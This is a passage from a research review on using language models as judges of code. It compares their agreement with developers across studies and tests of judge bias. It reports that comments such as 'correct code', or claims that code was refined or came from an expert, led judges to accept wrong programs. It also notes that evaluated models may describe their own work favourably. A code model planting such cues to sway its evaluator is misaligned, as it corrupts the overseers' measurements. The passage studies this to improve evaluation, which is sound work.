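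GPT-4-turbo may also be biased against human-written code. On Java, it accepted 53% of the human-written functions, all of which had passed their tests, compared with 72% of all passing functions. It also underestimated the pass rate of human-written code by 47 percentage points, while overestimating that of code from the eight models by 19 to 41. This difference is weaker evidence of bias, because the pass rate of the human-written code was 100% and could only be underestimated.

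GPT-4-turbo did better on summaries of code. Nine people rated 1,163 summaries, and Crupi and colleagues compared the judge's ratings with the median human rating. For how well a summary covered the code, the judge's agreement with people (alpha) was 0.58 for Java and 0.63 for Python, compared with 0.81 and 0.69 between people. For conciseness, the judge's agreement was 0.40 and 0.36. These results look much better than the correlation of 0.26 that Wang and colleagues found, though alpha and correlation are different measures. One likely reason for the gap is that Crupi and colleagues asked about coverage and conciseness separately. The judge and people can both give a long step-by-step summary a high mark for coverage, even if they would disagree about its overall quality.

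Newer models are much better at narrow yes-or-no judgments. The agents tested in *CheckerBench* (2026) write static-analysis checkers, which scan source code for flaws without running it. Claude Opus 5 and three people answered the same 600 yes-or-no questions about the agents' work, including whether particular warnings were false alarms. The model matched the majority of the three people on 92.7% of the questions. Kappas calculated from the published counts range from 0.76 to 0.86 across the six sets of 100 items. In the set with the lowest kappa, Claude Opus 5 accepted 7 of the 37 items that people rejected, or 19%, whereas GPT-4-turbo had accepted half of the failing Java functions. This comparison somewhat favors Claude Opus 5, because its questions were specific and had rubrics written for them.

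The most recent judges can also match human ratings on larger tasks. *sudo L7* (2026), a November study of whether coding agents can work like senior engineers, had models and engineers check agents' work against rubric criteria. On five tasks, each model matched the first engineer's verdicts 85–86% of the time, and a second engineer matched them 85% of the time. The engineers also chose the better of two attempts at the same task, which is closer to judging usefulness. Gemini 4 Argon and the second engineer each agreed with the first engineer on 14 of 15 pairs, Claude Fable 5.1 on 13, and GPT-6 Astra on 9.

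These figures may be much too high. When the models were unanimous, both engineers saw the models' verdict before confirming or overturning it, which probably made them agree more with the models and with each other. The sample is also only 15 pairs, so a judge that matches 14 of them could have a true match rate as low as 68%.

### The results side by side

The figures below can be compared only when they use the same measure, and even then only loosely. Where a study tested several judges, the table shows the best judge's result. For Crupi and colleagues, it shows GPT-4-turbo's.

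| Measure | Study and task | What the labels recorded | Judge with labels | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | Wang and colleagues, functions | Overall grade, near usefulness | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Pearson | Wang and colleagues, translation | Overall grade, near usefulness | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Pearson | Wang and colleagues, summaries | Overall grade of a text | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Pearson | Zhou, Kim and colleagues, one-line answers | Usefulness, as repair needed | 0.71 | – |
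| Spearman | Kumarappan and colleagues, completions | Relevance and helpfulness, near usefulness | 0.81 | 0.76 (ICC) |
| Alpha | Huang and colleagues, shell commands | Correctness in three grades | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Alpha | Crupi and colleagues, summaries | Coverage of the code | 0.58 Java, 0.63 Python | 0.81 Java, 0.69 Python |
| Kappa | Crupi and colleagues, functions | Test results | 0.21 Java, 0.10 Python | – |
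| Kappa | Zhou, Kim and colleagues, one-line answers | Usefulness, single graders | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Kappa | *CheckerBench*, checkers | Specific yes-or-no questions | 0.76 to 0.86 | – |
| Percent agreement | *sudo L7*, engineering tasks | Rubric criteria | 85–86% | 85% |

### How the choice of code changes the figure

A correlation depends on how much the code varies in quality. Suppose people grade four decent snippets 3, 3, 4 and 4, and the judge grades them 3, 4, 3 and 4. The correlation is 0, so the judge can't tell good from very good. Adding four obviously bad snippets that both people and the judge grade 0 raises Pearson's r to 0.96 and Spearman's ρ to 0.89 over all eight. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, also rises, from 0 to 0.60, even though the judge is no better at telling the decent snippets apart.

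More generally, suppose the judge's grade equals the human grade plus a random error. If σ_h is the standard deviation of the human grades and σ_e that of the errors, then

r = σ_h / √(σ_h² + σ_e²)

If a judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, its scores correlate with human grades at 0.89 when the human grades have a standard deviation of 1.4, and at 0.58 when they have a standard deviation of 0.5. If a team's code model improves and stops producing the worst code, the human grades vary less, and the judge's correlation may fall even though its errors are the same size.

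A sample made of two contrasting groups has the same effect. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), one person and a judge rated 20 pairs of code recovered from compiled programs, each pairing the raw output with a version tidied by a language model. The Spearman correlation for "overall usefulness" was 0.77, but a judge could achieve most of that correlation just by telling tidy code from untidy code. The person's average rating rose from 3.00 for raw code to 4.25 for tidied code. The judge's rose 2.8 times as much, mainly because the two disagreed about the raw code. If the person was right, relying on the judge would greatly exaggerate the benefit of tidying.

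Kumarappan and colleagues deliberately sampled completions from across the range of scores. This makes it easier to see how the judge behaves at each level, but the 0.81 may not apply to the output of a single strong model as a result. Huang and colleagues left out commands identical to the original, which any competent judge would accept, so agreement on an ordinary batch would probably have been higher than 0.70.

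The simplest precaution is to recalculate the correlation without the snippets people gave the lowest grade, and report the average size of the judge's errors alongside it.

### Other reasons the figures differ

Some studies compare the judge with the average rating of several people, which raises its measured agreement. In DevBench, the judge's correlation of 0.81 with the average of three people corresponds to about 0.74 with a single person. The difference is larger when people agree less with each other. If their intraclass correlation (ICC) were 0.3, the same 0.81 would correspond to about 0.59.

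SWE-Judge's two results on the one-line answers differ even more, but both the labels and the measure changed. The Pearson correlation of 0.71 compared the judge with merged grades, while the kappa of 0.24 compared it with individual graders and gave no credit for near misses. The graders' kappa with each other was only 0.26, so the judge's low kappa mostly reflects graders using the five-point scale differently. These similar kappas don't establish that the judge was bad or that it could replace a reliable grader.

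None of these studies measured exactly whether a developer would use the code after minor corrections. The repair scale for the one-line answers comes closest, followed by the helpfulness scores in DevBench and the overall grades from Wang and colleagues. Zhou, Kim and colleagues prompted SWE-Judge to assess functional correctness, even though the human grades were about usefulness. That mismatch may matter little for a single line of Python, which is usually either right or easy to fix, but it matters more for larger changes, as the maintainers' rejections in METR's study showed.

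Harder tasks are also harder to judge. Zhou, Kim and colleagues found that SWE-Judge's average correlation with test results was 0.75 on introductory Python problems and 0.43 on competition problems. It had a reference solution for both. Teams rarely have one for new code that nobody has read. The judges studied by Wang and colleagues and by Crupi and colleagues worked without a reference, so those studies are closer to practice in that respect, but their models are long out of date.

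## Where judges and developers systematically disagree

An LLM judge whose scores correlate with developers' grades at 0.7 still misgrades many snippets. Random errors mostly cancel when a team averages thousands of scores, but averaging doesn't remove systematic errors, which push scores in the same direction each time.

Suppose each score is the developers' grade plus a fixed bias b and a random error with standard deviation σ. The average score for n snippets then typically misses the developers' average by

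√(b² + σ² / n)

On a scale from 0 to 4, if a judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.8 and no bias, its average rating for 10,000 snippets is off by about 0.008. With a bias of 0.3, the average is off by about 0.3, and rating another 90,000 snippets would not reduce the bias.

An agreement coefficient shows little about whether a judge consistently scores too high or too low. In *Prompt Quality and Pull Request Outcomes* (2026), a language model and people scored 80 prompts that developers had written for coding assistants. Weighted kappa was 0.53 for how much context a prompt supplied and 0.32 for how well it dealt with verification. But the model's context scores averaged 0.45 points lower than people's, and the average size of an error was 0.475, so nearly all the error was underestimation. Its verification errors averaged 0.338 points in size but almost cancelled out. This left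 a bias of 0.037, so the model estimated the average verification score far more accurately than the average context score, despite the lower kappa.

A one-sided error can be tolerable if a team knows its direction. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) used a judge to decide whether a model had acceptably combined two developers' conflicting edits. On 292 human-labelled cases, the judge accepted none of the resolutions that people had rejected and only 64.6% of those they had accepted. The paper therefore treats the judge's acceptance rates as lower bounds. These bounds are not fully reliable, however, because the same judge later accepted four of the five resolutions that failed an automatic check of syntax and structure.

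A judge that scores everything 0.3 too low still ranks two code models correctly. A bias towards some feature of the code is worse because it can change the ranking. For example, a judge that overrates long explanations also overrates whichever model writes them. A similar bias may have affected *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), which used keyword rules to sort later changes to code by their purpose. Under those rules, people modified code written by the AI agent Devin for different reasons than code written by humans (p < 0.001), but no difference appeared when any of the language models did the same sorting. With a large sample, a difference can be statistically significant even if it comes from the classifier rather than the code.

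### What developers and judges weigh differently

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, looks for biases of this kind with a method called TRACE. It starts from choices that developers made in three settings, with about 500 pairs in each:

- In autocompletion, an editor extension offers two completions and the developer inserts one.
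- In chat, the developer asks for code and picks the better of two replies.
- In instructed editing, the developer highlights some code, describes a change and picks one of two edits.

Thirteen judges then predicted the developers' choices. They included general models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, models trained specifically to judge, and two reward models, which give each answer a score but no written verdict. All thirteen date from 2025 or earlier. The best judge in each setting matched developers on 68.1% of completions, 67.4% of chat replies and 56.1% of edits, compared with 50% for random guessing.

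Even these figures overstate the judges' accuracy, because they leave out the pairs on which a judge's verdict changed when the order was reversed. The researchers also report an overall accuracy that appears to count changed verdicts as wrong, so dividing it by the accuracy on stable verdicts gives the share of verdicts that were stable. For the winner in chat, Atla Selene 1, that share is only 36%. If a coin toss had decided the other pairs, its accuracy would have been about 56%. By the same calculation, GPT-5 mini, which gave stable verdicts on 88% of the chat pairs, would have reached 64%. In editing, the winning accuracy of 56.1% rests on roughly 285 pairs, and the best of 13 judges guessing at random could score that high by luck.

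TRACE then tries to explain the disagreements:

1. GPT-4o lists differences between the paired responses in a sample. Three engineers also explain their own choices on 30 pairs per setting. A model merges both lists into ten rubric items for each setting, such as "explicitness and clarity".
2. For every pair and item, GPT-5.1 records which response does better, or a tie.
3. A logistic regression predicts the developers' choices from these scores, and a separate regression does the same for each judge.

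Apart from a constant, each regression has the form

log(odds of choosing the second response) = β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + … + β₁₀s₁₀

Here s is 1 if the second response does better on an item, −1 if the first does, and 0 for a tie. The coefficient β measures how much the item influences the choice, so subtracting the developers' β from a judge's shows whether the judge gives the item too much or too little weight.

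In chat, GPT-5 favored explanations of the code more than developers did. Its coefficient for explanation was 0.355 higher, which multiplies the odds by about 1.43. If developers split evenly between a well-explained reply and a barely explained one, GPT-5 would choose the former 59% of the time. Three other judges showed the same tendency. The researchers conclude that judges prefer longer explanations in chat while people prefer shorter ones. Judges also gave too little weight to detail specific to the developer's problem. In autocompletion and editing, they tended to undervalue explicit, readable code.

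The paper lists 35 cases in which a judge's coefficient differed detectably from the developers'. Chance alone would produce about 20 such differences, since 13 judges and 30 items make 390 comparisons with 95% confidence intervals. The eight items that still differed detectably after the researchers pooled the judges are better evidence of systematic disagreement. In autocompletion, for instance, five judges undervalued clarity and none detectably overvalued it. However, all the judges in a setting are compared with the same human coefficient, which is estimated from about 500 choices. If that estimate were too high by chance, every judge would seem to undervalue the item. A new set of developers' choices would show whether this had happened.

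The rubric labels also need careful interpretation. One task asked for a method that counts, for each day, how many consecutive previous days had a stock price no higher than that day's. The first completion looped over all the days. The second set the first day's answer separately, with `out[0] = 1`, and started the loop on the next day. The developer chose the second, but five of the eight judges with stable verdicts chose the first. GPT-5.1 rated the second higher for clarity but lower for "functional and logical alignment", on the grounds that it strayed from the minimal pattern. Handling the first day separately doesn't necessarily change what the code does, though. The paper claims that judges overvalue working code in autocompletion, but part of this effect may be a preference for minimal code.

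### Verdicts that change while the code stays the same

A judge and a developer can prefer different completions without either being mistaken. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, avoided this ambiguity by using Jiang and colleagues' pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Without changing the code, they added short notes about the answers to the judge's prompt. One note called the first answer a refined revision and the second an unrefined draft. Another attributed the first to a well-known model and the second to an anonymous system. The notes described the first answer the same way whether it was right or wrong, so they gave no evidence of which answer was correct.

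The table gives the accuracy of an OpenAI model that the paper calls only "GPT", when the correct answer came first.

| Note on the correct answer | Writing code | Repairing code | Writing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 82.9% | 77.5% |
| Refined revision | 89.2% | 92.5% | 76.8% |
| Confident, constructive tone | 88.9% | 92.1% | 84.4% |
| From a well-known model | 82.5% | 86.3% | 62.5% |
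| From the judge's own model family | 79.9% | 82.1% | 74.5% |
| In a style that 90% of developers prefer | 73.8% | 78.3% | 62.8% |
| Extended and highly detailed | 70.0% | 77.7% | 61.7% |
| Rich formatting and trivia | 76.5% | 76.8% | 61.0% |

Judging tests was the most fragile task, with a drop of up to 16.5 points. The increases are also a concern, because a note that draws the judge to the first answer should do so even when that answer is wrong. Zhao and colleagues tested two small open models, but not GPT, with the correct answer second. With the note about a confident tone, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B scored 92.6% on code-writing pairs when the right answer came first and 8.4% when it came second. It picked the first answer 93% of the time when that answer was right and 92% of the time when it was wrong, so the code had almost no influence on the verdict.

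The order of the answers mattered even without a note. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B scored 61.0% on code writing when the right answer came first and 44.3% when it came second. Qwen3-4B did better when the right answer came second (75.4%) than when it came first (67.5%), although it returned a usable verdict on only about half of these pairs. Order bias is the easiest to handle because a team can shuffle the answers. A preference for first place then helps and hurts each code model equally often, so the error becomes random instead of systematic. Length and style can't be shuffled this way because they are part of the code.

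TRACE found that judges favored longer explanations. A note describing the correct answer as extended and detailed made GPT less likely to choose it, but the note only claimed that the answer was long. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested actual length by making programs longer without changing what they did. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 36.5% of wrong Python programs in their original form and 53.4% after the researchers added eight functions that the program never called. It also accepted more correct programs after the padding. Adding a single unused function had no consistent effect across judges.

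Other cosmetic changes also made LLM judges accept more wrong programs. Replacing every variable name with 24 random letters raised Gemini's acceptance of wrong Python programs from 36.5% to 48.2%, though a developer would find such a program much harder to use. Adding a comment reading "correct code" raised GPT-4o's acceptance of wrong programs from 36.9% to 49.0%.

Claiming that an answer came from GPT's own model family hardly changed its judgments, but this doesn't rule out self-preference. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes self-preference as favouring output that resembles the judge's own, so a familiar style could trigger it without a label. A proper test would use human labels to compare the judge's errors on code from its own family with those on code from other families.

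Running the judge twice won't expose these biases, because an irrelevant cue can make verdicts more repeatable just by being present on every run. On pairs of tests, GPT repeated its verdict 70% of the time without a note and 82% of the time with the note about formatting and trivia, although that note had lowered its accuracy.

People might also be swayed by notes and comments about the code. Neither experiment had a human control group, and a developer told that one answer had been revised for correctness would reasonably favour it. Roy's survey respondents also said they demand more evidence for AI-written code. But in ordinary use, the notes and comments often come from the model under evaluation, which may describe its own work as refined or thoroughly tested. Removing such claims before judging is safer, unless developers will see them too. Asking the judge to write test cases first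 is a weaker remedy. When Moon and colleagues tried this with Gemini, the average shift on wrong programs fell from 8.4 to 4.1 points, but accuracy on unaltered programs also fell, from 71.6% to 66.8%.

### Code that is almost right

A judge's verdict can change when code is altered only cosmetically, and stay the same when a tiny change breaks the program. Fedrushkov, He and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic vs. Structural Signals*, tested judges on HumanEval-X, a version of the HumanEval problems in several programming languages. The judges, particularly the larger ones, did well on solutions that models had written, but they failed to distinguish correct solutions from copies with one minimal alteration.

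Fedrushkov and colleagues also tried a score that involves no explicit judgment. They measured how probable a language model finds the code, given the task:

log p(code | task) = Σ log p(token | task, earlier tokens)

A token is a word, symbol or piece of one. This score did worse on model-written solutions, but it consistently separated the original solutions from the altered copies. A likely reason is that changing `<` to `<=` puts an unexpected token in a familiar place. The originals may also have been in the model's training data, since HumanEval's solutions have been public since 2021, so the advantage could be smaller on new code.

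Judges don't always miss small bugs. Those that Crupi and colleagues tested caught most inserted bugs, though partly by rejecting altered code in general.

The weakness matters more as code models improve, because the remaining errors are harder to see. Suppose a judge rejects 90% of badly broken code and 30% of code with a subtle bug. If four fifths of the faulty code in the validation sample is badly broken, the judge rejects 78% of the faulty code. If a better model then writes the code and only a fifth of its faulty code is badly broken, the same judge rejects 42%, so the validation result no longer applies.

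Human labels may not reveal that a judge has missed a bug. Hurried developers can easily overlook a wrong comparison sign or a condition that deletes zeros along with None, and a judge that misses the same bug will agree with them.

### Developers disagree with each other

Judges and developers disagree partly because developers' choices are hard for anyone to predict. The three engineers who helped build TRACE's rubrics reviewed 30 pairs in each setting, and their majority choice matched the original developer's on 83% of completions, 70% of chat replies and 67% of edits. With so few pairs, each figure could be off by about 15 points. Still, for a judge that scores 56% on edits, the engineers' 67% is a fairer comparison than a perfect score.

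*Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) studies choices in which neither answer is supposed to be wrong. Its dataset has 2,944 pairs of Python snippets that solve the same problem but differ in commenting, modularity, computational complexity or readability. Seventy-three people with computer science degrees and software engineering backgrounds rated the pairs from 0 (strongly prefer the first) to 5 (strongly prefer the second), with three people rating each pair.

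Mokhova and colleagues measured disagreement as the average distance between two people's ratings of the same pair. It was 1.74 points overall, ranging from 1.49 for readability to 1.93 for commenting. Two people picking numbers from 0 to 5 at random would differ by 1.94 on average. Real raters may use the ends of the scale more than random ones, so they may have agreed somewhat about commenting, but they can't have agreed much.

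A model's disagreement score is the distance between its rating and the average of the three human ratings. This is more lenient than the measure for people, which is the average distance between two people's ratings. For example, three people compared a sparsely commented Fibonacci function with a heavily commented one and gave ratings of 5, 1 and 1, which are 2.67 apart on average. GPT-5 mini, which the paper calls GPT-5, gave a 3. Its score is only 0.67 because the human average is 2.33, even though its rating is two points from each person's. Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall score of 1.49 therefore doesn't show that it was closer to developers than they were to each other.

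GPT-5 mini scored 1.85 despite the lenient measure. If people and the model all answered at random, the expected score would be 1.65. The model did not predict who would prefer what, but its ratings as a whole had nearly the same distribution as people's. Mokhova and colleagues compared the distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. GPT-5 mini's divergence was 0.12, and the other four models' ranged from 0.28 to 0.72.

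A judge of usefulness could fail in the same way. Suppose developers find 70% of a batch useful, and a judge labels a random 70% of the snippets useful. The overall shares match, so a team that compared only those would not notice the problem, but a team that calculated kappa would. On the next batch, where developers find only 30% useful, the judge still reports 70%.

Models' stated preferences were also a poor guide to their choices. Mokhova and colleagues asked each model whether it preferred, say, minimal or extensive comments, and separately had it choose between two snippets that differed in this way. GPT-5 mini chose the snippet that matched its stated preference only 25% of the time. This is another reason to distrust a rubric based on a judge's stated preferences.

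### When the judge is wrong and when people are

An LLM judge can be wrong to depart from developers' ratings even when developers disagree with each other. When a disagreement rests on a checkable claim, running the code will often show who is mistaken.

Moon and colleagues give an example of a judge's error that no developer's taste could justify. A program was supposed to count the prime numbers up to 300 by looking for divisors of each number. Its search began with `range(1, ...)`, and since 1 divides everything, the program rejected every number and printed 0 instead of 62. The judge rated the program incorrect, but rated it correct once a comment attributed it to a code expert.

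The Fibonacci function shows how the human rating could be the wrong one. According to its comments, the function handles incorrect input, and it does print a warning for negative numbers. But it numbers its terms from 1, so 0 is also invalid, and the check `n<0` misses it. Calling the function with 0 prints the warning twice and then crashes. If a developer trusted the comments and rated the function as ready to use, and a judge marked it down for the crash, the judge would be right. The developer would probably agree after seeing the function fail.

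Other disagreements remain even when everyone knows the facts. Mokhova and colleagues examined 20 pairs on which GPT-5 mini disagreed with at least one expert about computational complexity. In some, the model favoured code that was faster on average, whereas an expert might care more about the worst case. Either preference can be sensible, depending on the program. But if the purpose is to predict usefulness to the developer who will use the code, a judge that applies different priorities is a poor stand-in, even if those priorities are defensible. In other pairs, the model made an error by ignoring known limits on an algorithm's speed.

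Whether a judge's rating is wrong also depends on what the rating is for. When Moon and colleagues added comments that misdescribed the task to correct Java programs, GPT-4o accepted 59.8% of them, down from 86.5%. The extra rejections were wrong as verdicts on functional correctness, but a developer rating usefulness might well mark the same programs down, because someone has to find and remove the false comments.

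A team can't sort its disagreements this way from the labels alone. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, the language models came close to the highest agreement that noisy human labels allow, and any further agreement could have meant copying the first author's mistakes. Adding labellers doesn't necessarily solve this. The labellers in Liu's study of teachers' messages all tended to apply some tags too rarely, so their agreement with each other hid the error. Methods that learn from disagreements, such as CriterAlign, risk passing on people's oversights along with their preferences. Before adjusting a judge, a team could have a developer reread and run a sample of the disputed snippets, then record a new rating before seeing the judge's reasons.

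## Testing a judge without human labels

Human labels cost money and are sometimes wrong, so researchers at IBM have looked for test cases with known right answers. If a model writes the same program in two languages, summaries of the two versions should match. If someone deliberately damages a good program, it should get a lower score. A team can generate thousands of these cases without asking a developer to rate any.

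### Matching summaries

Farchi and colleagues describe their method as a graph. Each node is a type of artifact, such as a description of a program, a COBOL program, a Java program or a summary. An edge between two nodes means that a language model produces the second artifact from the first. Each edge also has a label, which shows whether the model is a strong one that the team trusts or the one that the team wants to test. The method works as follows:

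1. A person picks a few broad topics, such as string manipulation. A model expands them into program ideas, and then into detailed descriptions that don't depend on any programming language.
2. The trusted model writes a program from each description in several languages.
3. The trusted model summarizes each program.
4. Candidate judges compare pairs of summaries. Two summaries that started from the same description should match, apart from implementation details. Two that started from different descriptions should not.
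5. The team keeps the judge that gives the expected answer most often. It then has the model under test take over one of the steps, and uses the judge to check whether the results still match.

One of the paper's descriptions asks for a program that checks whether two strings are anagrams by converting both to lowercase, sorting their letters and comparing the results. The trusted model turns this description into COBOL and summarizes the COBOL, and separately turns it into Java and summarizes the Java. The judge should call the two summaries similar in either order, even if the COBOL summary mentions data declarations. A second description asks for a solution to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The judge makes a mistake if it calls a summary of that program similar to either anagram summary.

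A chain of translations can also end in the original language. If a model translates a COBOL program into Java, then into Python and back into COBOL, the first and last programs should do the same thing.

### A perfect score on an easy test

Farchi and colleagues generated 40 program ideas, ten for each of four topics, and had the trusted model write each program in COBOL, PL/I (another older business language) and Java. This gave three pairs of summaries per program, or six counting both orders. Formatting errors made some programs unusable, which left 232 matching pairs. The researchers added 232 randomly chosen pairs of summaries of different programs. Two judges then rated the similarity of each pair from 1 to 7, with 4 or more counting as a match. Both judges classified all 464 pairs correctly, and neither changed its verdict when the order of the summaries was reversed.

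These pairs were easy to classify. A random pair might contain a database query and a program that reverses strings, and counting shared words would probably tell those apart. The researchers therefore repeated the test on two groups of similar programs, sorting algorithms and methods for searching graphs. The first judge was 98.4% accurate, with three mistakes in 192 pairs, and the second was 99.5% accurate, with one mistake.

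The table shows the scores of the pairs that each judge accepted as matches.

| Score | Judge 1, mixed programs | Judge 2, mixed programs | Judge 1, similar programs | Judge 2, similar programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 23 | 21 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 44 | 113 | 2 | 59 |
| 6 | 156 | 85 | 89 | 34 |
| 7 | 8 | 13 | 5 | 3 |

Going by the counts, all four mistakes involved pairs of different programs that scored exactly 4. A cut-off of 5 would have avoided them, but it would have rejected about a tenth of the matching pairs in the first experiment.

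The two judges were almost equally accurate, but they use the scale differently, which also shifts their averages. On the mixed programs, matching pairs averaged 5.65 from the first judge and 5.39 from the second. On the similar programs, without the mistakes, the averages were 6.03 and 5.42. If a team switched from the first judge to the second between two releases, its average score would fall by 0.3 to 0.6 points even if the code model had not changed. A fixed correction wouldn't solve this, because the gap between the judges depends on the programs.

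### What the labels take for granted

The expected answers are correct only if the trusted model preserves the meaning of each description. Suppose it omits the conversion to lowercase from the COBOL version of the anagram program. The Java program would then accept "Listen" and "Silent" as anagrams, but the COBOL program would not. The test would penalize a judge that correctly rated the two summaries as different and reward one that overlooked the difference. Since both judges scored 100%, either the trusted model made no such errors or both judges overlooked them.

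Matching summaries can also hide a fault in the code. The paper includes a C++ program for multiplying matrices, along with the trusted model's summary of it. The function reads the first row of each matrix without checking that the row exists, so an empty matrix can crash it. The summary describes the program as having a "clear and concise structure" but doesn't mention this fault, so a judge that sees only summaries can't find it.

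Comparing summaries is a different task from rating usefulness. A judge could be excellent at recognizing that two texts describe the same program and still fail to predict whether a developer would want the code.

Farchi and colleagues acknowledge that success on small programs doesn't guarantee success on large ones, so they propose building larger programs that call several small ones in turn. This tests whether a judge can handle length, but the parts of real business software often depend on each other in ways that such a chain of calls would not reproduce. The researchers also worry that developers will tune a model to any test cases they have seen. Automatic generation has an advantage over human labels here, because a team can replace its test cases whenever it has the computing power to generate new ones.

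### Versions of falling quality

A later IBM method, REFINE, tests whether a judge can tell good work from bad. Fandina, Farchi and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Validation of LLM-based Evaluators for Software Engineering Artifacts*, produce three versions of an output for each input, from best to worst, and check whether the judge scores them in that order. They have three ways of lowering the quality:

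- They give the same task to smaller and smaller models. For translation from COBOL to Java, they used Llama 3 models with 70 billion, 3 billion and 1 billion parameters.
- They copy the beginning of a good summary and have a program called DeQrease write the rest. At each step, DeQrease takes the words that a model considers most likely and shifts the odds towards the less likely ones among them. In the first round, the copied part was 70% of the good summary's length for the middle version and 40% for the worst.
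- They have a model insert errors into good code. For COBOL, it first added two mistakes, such as `PERFROM` for `PERFORM`, and then changed half of the names in the program.

A small model sometimes writes a better translation than a larger one, so the three versions in a set aren't always in the intended order. REFINE checks each set with a two-way filter. A language model scores how well the output fits the input, and a second score measures how well the input fits the output, both on a scale of about 100 points. REFINE averages the two scores for each version and keeps the set only if the average never rises from the intended best version to the intended worst.

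The candidate judges then score the versions that remain. For k versions of one output, with o₁ the best and o_k the worst, a judge's result is

α(x) = [2 / (k(k − 1))] × Σ I[s(o_u) > s(o_v)]

where x is the input, s is the judge's score, the sum covers every pair with u < v, and I is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. In words, α(x) is the share of pairs in which the better version gets the higher score. The alignment score is the average of α(x) over all inputs.

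Suppose a judge gives 6, 6 and 3 to three versions in descending order of quality. It ranks the first and second versions above the third but ties them with each other, so it gets two of the three pairs right and α(x) = 2/3. Fandina and colleagues count ties as failures because otherwise a judge that gave everything a 6 would get a perfect score. Under their rule that judge gets 0, and one that picks whole numbers from 1 to 7 at random gets about 0.43.

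The rule also penalizes some good judges. A judge that only labels code as useful or not useful must give at least two of the three versions the same score, so it can never do better than 2/3. The filter keeps sets in which two versions tie, but a judge that also scores those two versions equally still loses a third of the marks.

### Results on COBOL

Fandina and colleagues tested 12 candidate judges, made from six models with two prompts each.

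| Task | Sets before filter | Sets after filter | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing COBOL, first round | 285 | 147 | Four candidates dropped out, and the rest were close together |
| Summarizing COBOL, smaller quality gaps | 285 | 138 | The top three all did worse, then two improved with a new prompt |
| Translating COBOL to Java | 241 | 174 | Scores varied widely |
| Writing COBOL from instructions | 300 | 234 | All but the weakest model scored high and close together |

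Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, failed on all three tasks. DeepSeek-Coder, a model trained specifically for code, did surprisingly badly on summaries and translations. The test was worth running because a team that chose its judge by reputation might have picked DeepSeek-Coder. Such tests also cost very little. For a similar label-free test of chatbot judges, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, reported that 19,500 comparisons cost under $7 and estimated that using human raters would cost about $82,000.

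IBM used REFINE to choose judges for its own model-training teams, and Fandina and colleagues report that on some tasks it raised alignment from below 0.7 to above 0.9. They keep the final judges confidential, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from better models, better prompts or fewer ties. Ties could matter a great deal, because if a judge that always gave 6, 6 and 3 switched to 6.2, 6.1 and 3.0, its alignment would rise from 0.67 to 1 even though its scores had barely changed. The new prompt for summaries allowed decimal scores, which the original prompts did not mention.

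That prompt also shows how a judge can order versions correctly while its scores mean little. It starts each summary at 7.0 and deducts 4% if the summary misstates the program's purpose. If the judge applied this rule literally, a summary with only that fault would still get 6.72, although IBM's own usefulness scale for summaries puts the minimum at 5. The alignment score doesn't reflect this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores.

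A high alignment score is also weaker evidence of a good judge when the models being compared differ greatly in quality. *LaajMeter* (Amram, Farchi and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with artificial judges and artificial code models. The stronger judge was unreliable on three of ten groups of difficult items, and the weaker judge was unreliable on all ten. The stronger judge preferred the better model's output about 80% of the time when the models were 2 points apart on a 30-point scale. The weaker judge also reached about 80% when the gap was 5 points, but only 67.5% when it was 2. Alignment scores can therefore rank judges on the same set of test cases, but a score of 0.9 can reflect different judge quality on different sets.

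### A filter with its own blind spots

About half of the summary sets failed REFINE's filter. In some, the damage probably didn't make the summary worse, while in others the filter may have missed a real difference in quality. Discarding the second kind makes the test easier for any judge that would have missed the same differences. Only people reading the summaries can tell the two kinds apart.

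The problem is more serious when the filter and the judge run on the same model. Llama 3 405B and Mistral Medium did the filtering for summaries and were also candidate judges. Llama 3 405B had also written the best version of each summary. The two models took two of the top three places in the first round. The other place went to DeepSeek-V3, which had no part in the filtering, so the overlap can't be the whole explanation. Filtering with models that are not candidates would still be safer.

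Amram and colleagues, several of whom also worked on REFINE, write that using one language model to evaluate how well another judges "merely shifts the problem up a level". REFINE's filter is less circular than that suggests, because the versions were built to differ and the filter only removes doubtful cases. But the argument does apply to every case where the filter rejected the intended order.

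Using several models doesn't necessarily help, because they may share the same habits. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three LLM judges rated how comprehensive some legal analyses were. They agreed with each other more than three people did (alpha of 0.41 versus 0.09), but each judge's correlation with the people's average was only 0.16 to 0.33. The paper concludes that the judges followed a pattern that models share rather than human judgment. Labels that noisy limit any judge's correlation to about 0.48, so the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Still, the judges' agreement with each other was clearly a poor guide to their agreement with people.

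### Consistency as a substitute for labels

Some tests look for contradictions in a judge's verdicts, so they don't need a known order of answers. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one of those verdicts must be wrong, whatever people think of the answers. Feng and colleagues tested 13 models this way, having them compare six answers to each of 650 chatbot questions. Their first measure is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the answers swap places. Their second is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking.

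Both measures predicted accuracy. Their rank correlations with the models' error rates on two labelled benchmarks were between 0.79 and 0.89. This is the best evidence that label-free tests can identify poor judges. However, the 13 models ranged from Claude 3 Haiku to the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a weak model is likely to be both inconsistent and inaccurate. The measures may be much less useful for choosing between two strong models.

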